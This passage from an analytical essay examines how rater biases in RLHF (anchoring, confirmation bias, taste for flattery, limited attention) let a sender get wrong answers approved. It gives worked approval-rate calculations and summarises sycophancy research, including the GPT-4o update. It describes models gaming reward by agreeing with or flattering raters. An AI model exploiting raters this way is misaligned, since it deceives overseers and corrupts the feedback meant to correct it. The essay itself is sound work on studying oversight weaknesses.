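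Geng and Guan describe the two errors as comparable in size, by the loose standard that neither error's effect on the final belief is more than ten times the other's. Between 74% and 96% of receivers met this standard, depending on the version of the game and the rational benchmark used. The strategic error was larger for 64% to 86% of receivers. The two errors were nearly unrelated across people, with rank correlations between 0.06 and 0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement. In *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, Guan concludes that a theory of persuasion needs both errors but can mostly ignore how they interact.

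De Clippel and Zhang's distortion functions describe only errors in probabilistic reasoning, because their receiver knows the whole signal. Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2021), in *Persuasion with endogenous misspecified beliefs*, model an error in strategic reasoning. Their receiver knows how the sender's original messages relate to the facts but not how he redacts them, and she interprets what is left without asking why the rest is missing. Raters seldom know how training has shaped a model's choice between a precise answer and a vague one, so they could easily make the same kind of mistake.

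Practice helped Geng and Guan's receivers only a little. They learned the colour of the box and the persuader's choice after every round, but their average naivety score only went from between 0.67 and 0.81 in the first ten rounds to between 0.57 and 0.80 in the last ten. People who had taken a course in probability or statistics made somewhat smaller updating errors, but they were no better at working out why the persuader had picked a vague plan.

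## Anchoring

Under the affine rule, a receiver's belief is a mixture of the correct posterior and a fixed belief. Psychologists call this kind of pull toward a fixed belief anchoring, but they use the word for at least three habits: staying too close to a prior belief, drifting toward irrelevant numbers, and relying on suggestions from someone who may know the answer. A rater's attachment to her prior makes her harder for a sender to persuade, but the other two habits can make her easier to persuade because the sender may be able to choose the numbers and suggestions.

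### Three habits with one name

The psychologist Ward Edwards gave the classic account of conservatism, the habit of staying too close to one's prior, in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). In his best-known example, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws eight red chips and four blue, returning each chip before the next draw. Each surplus red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, so the four surplus chips bring the odds to about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97. Edwards found that a typical person says 0.7 to 0.8. If the fixed belief in the affine rule is the prior of one half, those answers imply a weight on evidence between about 0.43 and 0.64.

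Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that an irrelevant number can shift people's estimates. They spun a wheel of fortune that gave some people the number 10 and others 65. Each person said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimates were 25 and 45. Since the anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20, people behaved roughly as if they gave the wheel's number 36% of the weight and their own knowledge 64%. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) still uses the 20-point gap as the human benchmark in a study of language models.

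A suggested label or an earlier reviewer's score usually carries some information, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. A rater should therefore move her judgment toward it, by an amount that depends on how reliable it is. She makes a mistake only if she moves too far or not far enough.

### A rater who stays close to her prior

Suppose a model answers 25% of a set of hard questions correctly, and a rater approves an answer if she is at least 60% sure it is right. She puts a weight of 0.7 on the correct posterior and 0.3 on her prior. These numbers come from Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, whose own story concerns an online marketplace that warns merchants about fraud. Solving the affine rule for the posterior at which she approves gives

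posterior needed = prior + (threshold − prior) / w = 0.25 + 0.35/0.7 = 0.75

Of 300 answers, 75 are correct. A correct reasoner approves a batch if at least 60% of it is right, so a calculating sender can present 50 wrong answers in the same convincing style as the 75 correct ones. She approves all 125, or about 42% of the total. The conservative rater requires 75% to be right, so the sender can include only 25 wrong answers. He approves 100 answers, one third of the total, and the false positive rate falls from 22% to 11%.

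The sender has to allow for this judge's bias, as he does with the judge who under-reacts. The mixture meant for a correct reasoner would raise her belief to only 0.495, so she would reject the whole batch. He loses a few approvals if he provides too much evidence, but all of them if he provides slightly too little, and Pan and colleagues use this asymmetry in their method for learning w. If w is below about 0.47, he can't persuade her at all, because even proof that an answer is correct would leave her less than 60% sure.

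The rater benefits from her conservatism. Suppose she gains 2 points for approving a correct answer and loses 3 for approving a wrong one, which puts her approval threshold at 0.60. The correct reasoner scores 75 × 2 − 50 × 3 = 0, the same as if she had rejected everything. The conservative rater scores 75 × 2 − 25 × 3 = 75.

Pan and colleagues show more generally that persuasion never leaves this kind of receiver worse off than no persuasion, because her belief lies between her prior and the correct posterior. Approving looks unfavorable at the prior, so if it looks acceptable partway to the correct posterior, it must look at least as good at the posterior itself.

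### When the sender sets the anchor

That guarantee depends on the rater's anchor being her own prior. Suppose instead that every answer, right or wrong, opens with a claim of 80% confidence. The claim carries no information about whether a particular answer is right, so a correct reasoner would ignore it. But a rater who anchors on it might hold a belief of 0.7 × the correct posterior + 0.3 × 0.8. She then approves at a correct posterior of (0.60 − 0.24)/0.7, or about 0.51, and the sender gets about 49% of the answers approved.

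The table repeats the calculation for other anchors. It is an extension of the affine rule, and no experiment has measured these approval rates.

| anchor | correct posterior needed | answers approved | false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 29% | 6% |
| 0.25 (her prior) | 0.75 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.60 (her threshold) | 0.60 | 42% | 22% |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 49% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 58% | 44% |

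An anchor of 0.60 gives the same result as correct reasoning, because any weighted average of 0.60 and 0.60 is 0.60. A higher anchor makes the rater easier to persuade than a correct reasoner, and a lower one makes her harder to persuade. The same is true of the buyer in de Clippel and Zhang's product example, where the break-even anchor is the value of her alternative. If the rater would otherwise cling to her prior, any anchor above 0.25 helps the sender.

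With the anchor at 0.80, the rater approves about 146 of 300 answers, and 71 of those are wrong. Under the payoffs used above, her total is about −63, so she would have done better to reject everything.

A lower weight on evidence magnifies the anchor's effect. If w is 0.5 and the anchor is her prior, the sender needs a posterior of 0.95 and gets only 26% of the answers approved. If w is 0.5 and the anchor is 1, her belief before she sees any evidence is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.625, and she approves everything. So to predict what a rater who gives evidence too little weight will approve, we also need to know her anchor.

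The calculation probably overstates the effect of extreme anchors. The affine rule gives an anchor the same weight however implausible it is, but a real rater may dismiss a claim of certainty or stop noticing an announcement she has read two hundred times.

Now suppose the suggestion is informative. A second model labels each answer correct or incorrect, and its label is right 80% of the time for both correct and wrong answers. It will label 60 of the 75 correct answers "correct", along with 45 of the 225 wrong ones, so only 57% of the 105 answers with that label are correct. A "correct" label should therefore raise the rater's belief that an answer is correct from 0.25 to 0.57, which leaves her just short of approving it. If she reads "80% accurate" as "80% likely to be right", she approves all 105, including the 45 wrong ones. An experimenter who only saw her follow the label could not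 distinguish the justified rise to 0.57 from the mistaken further rise to 0.80.

### When a stubborn receiver suits the sender

Conservatism can also help a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's, as in de Clippel and Zhang's example of Abe and his manager. Abe's payoff rose from 1/4 to 3/10 when the manager put a weight of 0.9 on the evidence, because he could tell her more without losing the venture to Bob.

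With the same numbers, Abe's payoff keeps rising as the manager becomes more conservative, reaching 1/2 at w = 0.6. At that point, even proof that the venture is good raises her belief only to 0.8, where she is still willing to keep Abe. He can therefore reveal everything he knows, and she launches only good ventures. His payoff stays at 1/2 until w falls below 1/3. Below that, even proof doesn't make her confident enough to launch anything, so he gets nothing.

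### People who check AI-suggested labels

Raters sometimes see another judgment before they make their own. The closest experiments to this situation come from annotation, in which people label text, images or video, often to produce training data. Many annotators now review labels that an AI has suggested.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid vaccination and community health. Workers decided which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends, appeared in each excerpt. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text credited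 to AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen.

When people couldn't see GPT-4's suggested themes, the majority chose 40% of them. When people could see them, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. The share of suggested themes chosen unanimously rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. The control group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while the group that saw the suggestions as plain text applied it to 19.

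Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score of a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, although neither model had become better at the task.

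GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Workers took about 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. (In a video-labelling study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators finished about 23% faster with AI help.) Workers failed simple checks of understanding 11.6% of the time overall, and the suggestions didn't change that rate, but workers who had them reported more confidence in their answers.

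Nobody knows the correct themes for a conversation about vaccines, so it is hard to say how much of this was error. Some workers may have recognised a theme they would otherwise have missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators who gave their own labels before seeing a model's had overlooked several examples that the model caught. But the rise in GPT-4's score is misleading either way, because its own suggestions had influenced the labels it was scored against.

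Beck, Eckman and colleagues chose a task with right answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against ten tables from company reports. Each screen stated a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions by hand so that they could control the errors. They randomly varied three features of the task:

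- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether a participant who rejected a value had to type in the correct one
- whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75

Beck and colleagues measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor the bonus meaningfully affected performance. The null result for the bonus fits Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 findings, though Beck and colleagues note that the bonus may have been too small or the top tenth too hard to reach.

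Requiring participants to type a correction made them reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones. Raw accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The requirement changed which mistakes people made without clearly changing how many. Ratings collected this way are still systematically biased toward the suggested answer, because raters are less likely to overturn it.

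Attitudes to AI mattered more. Some participants had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may go along with other qualities that make a good checker.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. The experiment can't show whether anchoring caused the low figure, because every group saw suggestions, and people who don't understand the rules might have made the same mistakes without them. On one table where the suggestion was right but confirming it took specialist knowledge, only 21% of participants accepted it, so they were not just agreeing with whatever they saw.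 The results show when people accept suggestions more readily, but not how far a suggestion moves their answers.

### Raters who see a draft judgment first

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) is the study closest to the rating of model outputs. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-German translations and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a GPT-4-based system had already marked possible errors. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and chose the final score themselves.

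Raters who saw the system's error marks finished with 1.63 marked errors per passage, close to the system's own 1.51, while unaided raters marked 0.45. The average score was 76.7 with the marks and 81.8 without them, perhaps because the marks drew attention to faults. The correlation between raters' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53 when they saw the marks.

The researchers also planted gross errors that the system had left unmarked. Assisted translators marked 71% of them, compared with 56% for unaided raters, so the system's marks had not stopped them from reading. But the undamaged version of a passage outscored the damaged one less often among assisted translators (76% of the time) than among unaided raters (86%). Translators accepted 84% of the system's marks just before one of these planted errors and 73% right after, so they were evidently paying attention to how reliable the system was.

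Whether following suggestions does harm depends largely on their quality. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), Mikulová, Straka and colleagues gave annotators the output of a highly accurate program for analysing sentence structure. The annotators worked faster and more consistently, with no loss of quality. In a 2019 study, *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, experts labelling texts in two fields did show a bias toward the suggested labels. After the suggestions stopped, the bias faded in one field but persisted in the other.

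Higher agreement among raters is weak evidence that their ratings have improved. Beck and colleagues note that people who have all seen the same suggestion may agree because they share its mistakes.

### What this means for preference ratings

In RLHF, raters usually compare answers, so some anchoring should cancel out. Under the affine rule, if a rater judges two answers with the same anchor in mind, the gap between her judgments shrinks to w times the true gap but keeps its sign. With w = 0.7, answers whose true quality is 0.6 and 0.5 seem 0.07 apart instead of 0.10. If her choices are as noisy as before, she will pick the better answer less reliably, which has the same effect as a lower β in the Bradley–Terry formula. Enough ratings would still put the answers in the right order.

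Different anchors can reverse the order. Suppose the better answer has an earlier score of 0.5 and the worse one has an earlier score of 0.8. The rater then gives the better answer 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 and the worse one 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. At this weight, the order reverses whenever the worse answer has the higher anchor and the gap in quality is less than three sevenths of the gap between anchors. This too is only a calculation from the affine rule, but it suggests that a score, a draft review or a statement of confidence is most dangerous when it differs between the answers for reasons unrelated to their quality.

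The translation study is consistent with this. Average scores fell by five points, but the assisted ratings of whole translation systems correlated with an earlier expert evaluation about as well as the unaided ones did. However, Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method may favour translation systems built on the same language model that marks the errors, in which case the anchor would differ between the systems being compared.

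A model's reputation can also anchor people's ratings of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. For instance, someone using GPT-3.5 might have read that it was GPT-5. Before starting, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people with an undersold one. After three tasks, the difference was smaller but still present. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the description, and did not predict how people's impressions changed.

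Morabito and colleagues conclude that anyone collecting preferences should hide which model wrote each answer, though they note that users may recognise a model from its output. Each participant rated only one model, so the study shows that a model's reputation has a lasting effect on people's impressions of it, but does not test whether reputation affects a choice between two answers.

Raters could also anchor on an earlier answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the first one they read may have set the standard for the others. The null result for the first three suggestions in *Bias in the Loop* doesn't rule this out, because those participants checked figures in separate tables and had no reason to compare them.

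Researchers who write about RLHF mostly expect such effects but have not measured them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists documented biases, including the extra influence of whatever comes first or last, and says they probably affect preference judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls distortion from rating conditions "plausible and testable".

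A direct test would show some raters randomly chosen earlier scores for answers of known quality, and compare their ratings with those of raters who saw no earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with random earlier scores for AI judges, but apparently nobody has published the equivalent for people making preference comparisons. An experiment with people would also provide an estimate of w for preference rating, to replace the 0.7 assumed here.

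## Confirmation bias and the preference for agreement

An anchored rater gives too little weight to evidence against her view, while a rater with confirmation bias can treat that evidence as support for it. Either bias can lead her to prefer answers that agree with her, but so can correct reasoning, wishful thinking or a liking for praise. We therefore can't tell why raters reward agreement just from finding that they do.

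### When contrary evidence looks like support

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents a simple model of confirmation bias. A person starts out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely. She sees pieces of evidence one at a time, each of which independently points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. Once she leans toward one hypothesis, she reads all evidence for it correctly but misreads each piece of evidence against it as support with probability q. She doesn't know she is doing this, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to what she thinks she has seen.

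If she leans the wrong way, the share of items she reads as support is

(1 − θ) + qθ

Suppose evidence is right 60% of the time and she misreads one contrary item in three. Out of 100 items, 40 wrongly support her view. The other 60 contradict it, but she reads 20 of those as support too, for a total of 60. That is also how many supporting items she would expect if her view were correct and she read everything accurately, so nothing in the tally would make her suspicious. (If she leans the right way, she counts about 73.)

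More evidence may not correct her, because each new item is more likely to strengthen the wrong belief than to weaken it. With these numbers, she has a 26% chance of becoming permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis, even with unlimited evidence. If she begins 60% sure of the wrong hypothesis, the chance is 51%. Rabin and Schrag prove that this can happen whenever q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ). If q is lower, she always reaches the truth eventually. The threshold is one contrary item misread in six when the evidence is right 60% of the time, and four in nine when it is right 90% of the time.

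The bias also distorts judgments based on only a few items. If the rater in the example reads three items and takes all three as support, she is 77% sure of her view. She should be 69% sure, because she may have misread the second and third. After ten apparently supportive items in a row, she is 98% sure when she should be 90% sure.

Someone who has recently changed her mind may be less confident than she should be, because she probably misread some of the evidence for her new view while she still held the old one. Rabin and Schrag nonetheless prove that an observer who knows how many pieces of evidence she read as supporting each view, but not their order, should expect her to be overconfident.

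The best evidence they cite for the bias is a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross, who asked 70 undergraduates to judge a nine-year-old girl's schoolwork. Some students saw her in a well-off neighbourhood and others in a poor one. Among students who saw nothing else, those shown the well-off neighbourhood put her reading level at grade 4.29, and those shown the poor one put it at 3.90. Other students also watched the same video of her answering questions with mixed success, and their estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71. In an older experiment, the views of supporters and opponents of the death penalty had moved further apart after both groups read the same studies, but the two groups might always have interpreted such studies differently. Darley and Gross avoided this problem by creating the difference in beliefs themselves.

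Confirmation bias requires evidence that is open to interpretation. Rabin and Schrag expect a teacher to misjudge an ambiguous answer more readily than a multiple-choice one, and a rater is presumably more likely to misjudge a political essay than a sum. They also point out that a teacher can reasonably use what she knows about a student to interpret an ambiguous answer. She goes wrong if she then treats the resulting grade as new evidence about the student. A rater makes the same mistake if she gives a vague answer the benefit of the doubt because the model is usually right, and then counts that answer as another success for the model.

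Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment on financial advice. Clients, like raters, judge a source whose quality they can't observe directly. Almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe about an adviser.

### Which senders benefit

De Clippel and Zhang note that the Rabin–Schrag model has no distortion function, because the same contrary message can lead the rater either to the correct posterior or to the one she would hold after the opposite message.

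The affine version of confirmation bias, which mixes in certainty about the state the rater already favours, does have a distortion function, but it leaves out the role of chance. Affine raters who start with the same prior and see the same evidence always agree, whereas two Rabin–Schrag raters with identical habits can read the same items and become certain of opposite conclusions. If w is above one half, conclusive evidence always leads an affine rater to favour the true state, so she can't fall into the permanent error described above.

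Both versions can be applied to two raters from earlier examples. The first knows that a model answers 30% of questions correctly, so she leans against each answer, and she approves one if she is at least 50% sure of it. The second knows that a model is right 70% of the time, so she leans in favour, but she must be at least 80% sure to approve. The table shows the most approvals a calculating sender could get per 100 answers, with the number of wrong answers among them in brackets.

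| how the rater reasons | leans against the answer | leans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| correctly | 60 (30) | 88 (18) |
| misreads one contrary message in three | 40 (20) | 92 (22) |
| affine rule with w = 2/3 | 40 (10) | 100 (30) |

Confirmation bias makes it harder for a sender to change the rater's mind and easier to keep her leaning the same way. Both versions of the bias lead the first rater to approve the same number of answers, but for different reasons. The misreading rater rejects a third of the convincing answers regardless of quality, including ten correct ones, and stronger evidence wouldn't help because she would misread it just as often. The affine rater responds to stronger evidence, so the sender has to include fewer wrong answers. When she leans in favour, however, she approves everything even after a message with no information.

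A user's question often reveals which way the user leans, which gives a language model an advantage the prosecutor lacked. If the user's approval determines the reward, the model can get a high reward by agreeing with each user, without having to change anyone's mind.

### Disagreement and agreement without bias

People with different priors can update correctly and still disagree. Suppose one rater thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true and another thinks it is 80% likely. Both read a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The first should now be 43% sure and the second 92%. They still disagree, but both have moved toward the claim. Under confirmation bias, the sceptic could have moved away from it. So if people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, the direction in which they move is a better test of bias than whether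 they still disagree.

Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara worked out in 2016 how to persuade a receiver whose prior differs from the sender's. De Clippel and Zhang show that this case does have a distortion function. The receiver's odds are the sender's correct odds multiplied by the ratio of the receiver's prior odds to the sender's. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a rater applies Bayes' rule perfectly but starts with the wrong prior. If she thinks the model is right 40% of the time, a sender can get up to 77% of its answers approved, compared with 60% if her prior were correct. If she thinks it is right only 20% of the time, the sender can get at most 47.5% approved.

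A correct reasoner may also think better of a source because it agrees with her, as Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argued in 2006 in a study of news media. Suppose a rater is 80% sure of a claim, and a source is equally likely to be 90% accurate or just guessing. The accurate source agrees with her if she is right and it is right, or if both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The guessing source agrees with the rater half the time. If the source agrees with her, the probability that it is the accurate one is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the probability is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%. The rater therefore has good reason to trust the source more when it agrees with her. If it disagrees, her confidence in the claim should also fall, from 80% to 63%.

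The more certain she is, the more a source's agreement with her affects her trust in it. If she were 95% sure, agreement would raise her trust to 63% and disagreement would cut it to 22%. This reasoning does no harm when her confidence is justified. But if many raters share a misconception, each of them will mark down the source that corrects it, and averaging their ratings won't remove the error.

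The calculation also assumes that no source flatters her. Suppose she thinks the source is equally likely to be accurate, to be guessing, or to be a flatterer who always agrees. Her belief that it is accurate starts at 33%, stays there if the source agrees with her, and rises to 34% if it disagrees, so agreement is no longer evidence of accuracy. If a rater keeps rewarding agreement after a model has been trained to flatter, she is making the strategic error that Geng and Guan measured, because she isn't considering why the source agrees.

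In other settings too, behaviour alone can't prove bias. Sabourian and Sibert (2008) describe three scenarios in which rational people act exactly as if they had some form of confirmation bias.

### Comfort and flattery

A rater may also believe what she would like to be true. In the model of motivated belief that de Clippel and Zhang include in their framework, the receiver dislikes moving away from a cherished belief but is penalised for departing from the correct one, so she chooses the best compromise. If both penalties grow with the square of the distance and the first counts half as much as the second, the compromise puts a weight of 2/3 on the correct posterior and 1/3 on the cherished belief. If the cherished belief is certainty in the view she already favours, she is the affine rater in the table. Nobody could tell from her ratings whether she had misjudged the evidence or preferred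 not to face it.

Flattery can win a rater's approval without changing her beliefs. Suppose she gains 1 point for a correct decision and another 0.2 points of pleasure for approving an answer that praises her. She will approve an answer she thinks is only 40% likely to be right. If the model is right 30% of the time, a sender who flatters her can get 75% of answers approved instead of 60%. She already knows how likely these answers are to be right, so teaching her to weigh evidence better would not change her ratings.

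### Sycophancy in preference data

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024), an early and influential study, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users challenged its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

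To test whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's published dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model used those comparisons to predict which response the human had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

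Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability of choosing a response by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a gap of 0.24 points in a Bradley–Terry reward model, a small advantage that further training can amplify. Raters also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

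This analysis can't establish why raters liked agreement. It holds truthfulness constant, but only as judged by GPT-4, and raters who trusted a source because it agreed with them would produce the same pattern in the data as raters who misread the evidence.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one they prepared a persuasive reply that endorsed it, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. This reward model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

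Crowdworkers without web access then chose between the endorsement and the explained correction, with five people judging each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had written the mistaken message, so a wish for praise of their own words can't explain their errors. Some may have shared the misconception, and others may have been unable to tell a sound explanation from a convincing false one, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

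Optimizing for the reward model's score had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used the score to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased toward users' stated preferences, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. The model was already sycophantic before this training began, so human preferences were probably not the only cause.

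### People who talk with agreeable assistants

More recent experiments have asked people to rate an assistant that responds to them personally. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either supported or criticized them.

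Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again, although affirmation made them less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. The first experiment varied tone separately from affirmation, with some replies worded in a warm, human-like way and others in a neutral, machine-like way. Tone did not significantly affect the quality ratings, so warmth doesn't explain the preference. In the second, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. They rated it higher than participants who thought an AI had written it, but both groups preferred affirmation.

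Participants often described the affirming assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who merely enjoyed flattery would have less reason to use these words, so the descriptions fit better with confirmation bias or with treating agreement as a sign of reliability. However, Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so participants may have been punishing criticism more than rewarding support. They had trouble finding a middle option because participants often took neutral replies as tacit approval.

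Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, came closer to separating the causes. They found that the one-sided facts agreeable chatbots presented made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while the chatbots' validation made people enjoy the conversations. An assistant could therefore earn good ratings through validation even if it presented the facts evenly. People also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

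According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), even a person who correctly applies Bayes' rule grows more confident without getting closer to the truth when the information she receives was chosen to agree with her.

The preference for agreement seems to have a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, another put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were mildly or strongly sycophantic. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. By the end, 82% of the accuracy-first version's answers were correct, compared with 60% for the default version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

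Participants nevertheless gave the accuracy-first version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the default. Making the assistant more sycophantic than the default brought no significant gain, perhaps because the default already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time on standard tests. The accuracy-first version may have disagreed in an unpleasant way, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the assistant expressed it. They also acknowledge that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks.

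The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) are better designed to isolate agreement. They compare an affirming assistant with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides, and some add a third that challenges the user. All the assistants received identical instructions about tone and style.

An experimenter could isolate the inference about reliability by telling participants beforehand how often the assistant is right. A correct reasoner who knew that a source was 90% accurate would trust it equally whether it agreed or disagreed with them, so any remaining preference for agreement would need another explanation. Cheng and colleagues, like Naveed and Fain, left participants to judge the assistant's reliability themselves.

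Not everyone likes being agreed with. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some complained that constant validation encouraged people to cut themselves off from friends who were trying to help, while others valued the support and said it improved their mental health.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

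The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved ratings from ordinary users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By 27 April, the company could see a problem. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day.

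According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

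The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that approval can rise while a model gets worse, but weaker evidence about why that happened. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the new reward. It also didn't say what made up the main reward signal, so readers can't tell from its account whether paid raters had been restraining sycophancy.

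User clicks also differ from paid ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes how preference labels for RLHF usually come from paid annotators in a managed production process. A ChatGPT user rates answers about her own life and work, decides when to click, and usually sees only one answer at a time. She is also the person the model is agreeing with. A paid rater reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery in it, though she may still share the stranger's mistake.

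## Limited attention

Even a rater with no prior opinion and no liking for praise can approve wrong answers because she lacks the time to check them. Verifying a long proof or a page of code might take an hour, but she may have only a few minutes, so she reads part of the answer and guesses about the rest. How easily a model can exploit her depends on whether her rating accounts for the part she hasn't read.

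Most economic models of limited attention assume that a person is rationally inattentive and knows she is missing something, an idea that goes back to work by Christopher Sims in 2003. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), for example, the receiver ignores some of what a sender provides because attending to all of it would take more effort than it is worth to her. She is less confident because she knows she has missed something. Other people attend to whatever stands out and don't realise that this has skewed their beliefs. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) treats this as a different mechanism and leaves it out of its model.

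### Checking five steps out of twenty

Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of questions correctly. Each answer is a 20-step derivation, and each wrong answer contains exactly one faulty step. The rater perfectly checks five randomly chosen steps in each answer, so she catches the fault in a wrong answer 5/20 = 25% of the time.

Out of 200 answers, 60 are right and 140 are wrong. The rater finds a fault in 35 and no fault in the other 165, of which only 60 (36%) are right. If she is rationally inattentive and approves only answers that are at least as likely to be right as wrong, she rejects all 165. Checking five steps was wasted effort, because she would have rejected everything without checking. She has to check at least 12 steps for an answer in which she finds no fault to be more likely right than wrong. If that would take too long, she should check nothing and reject everything.

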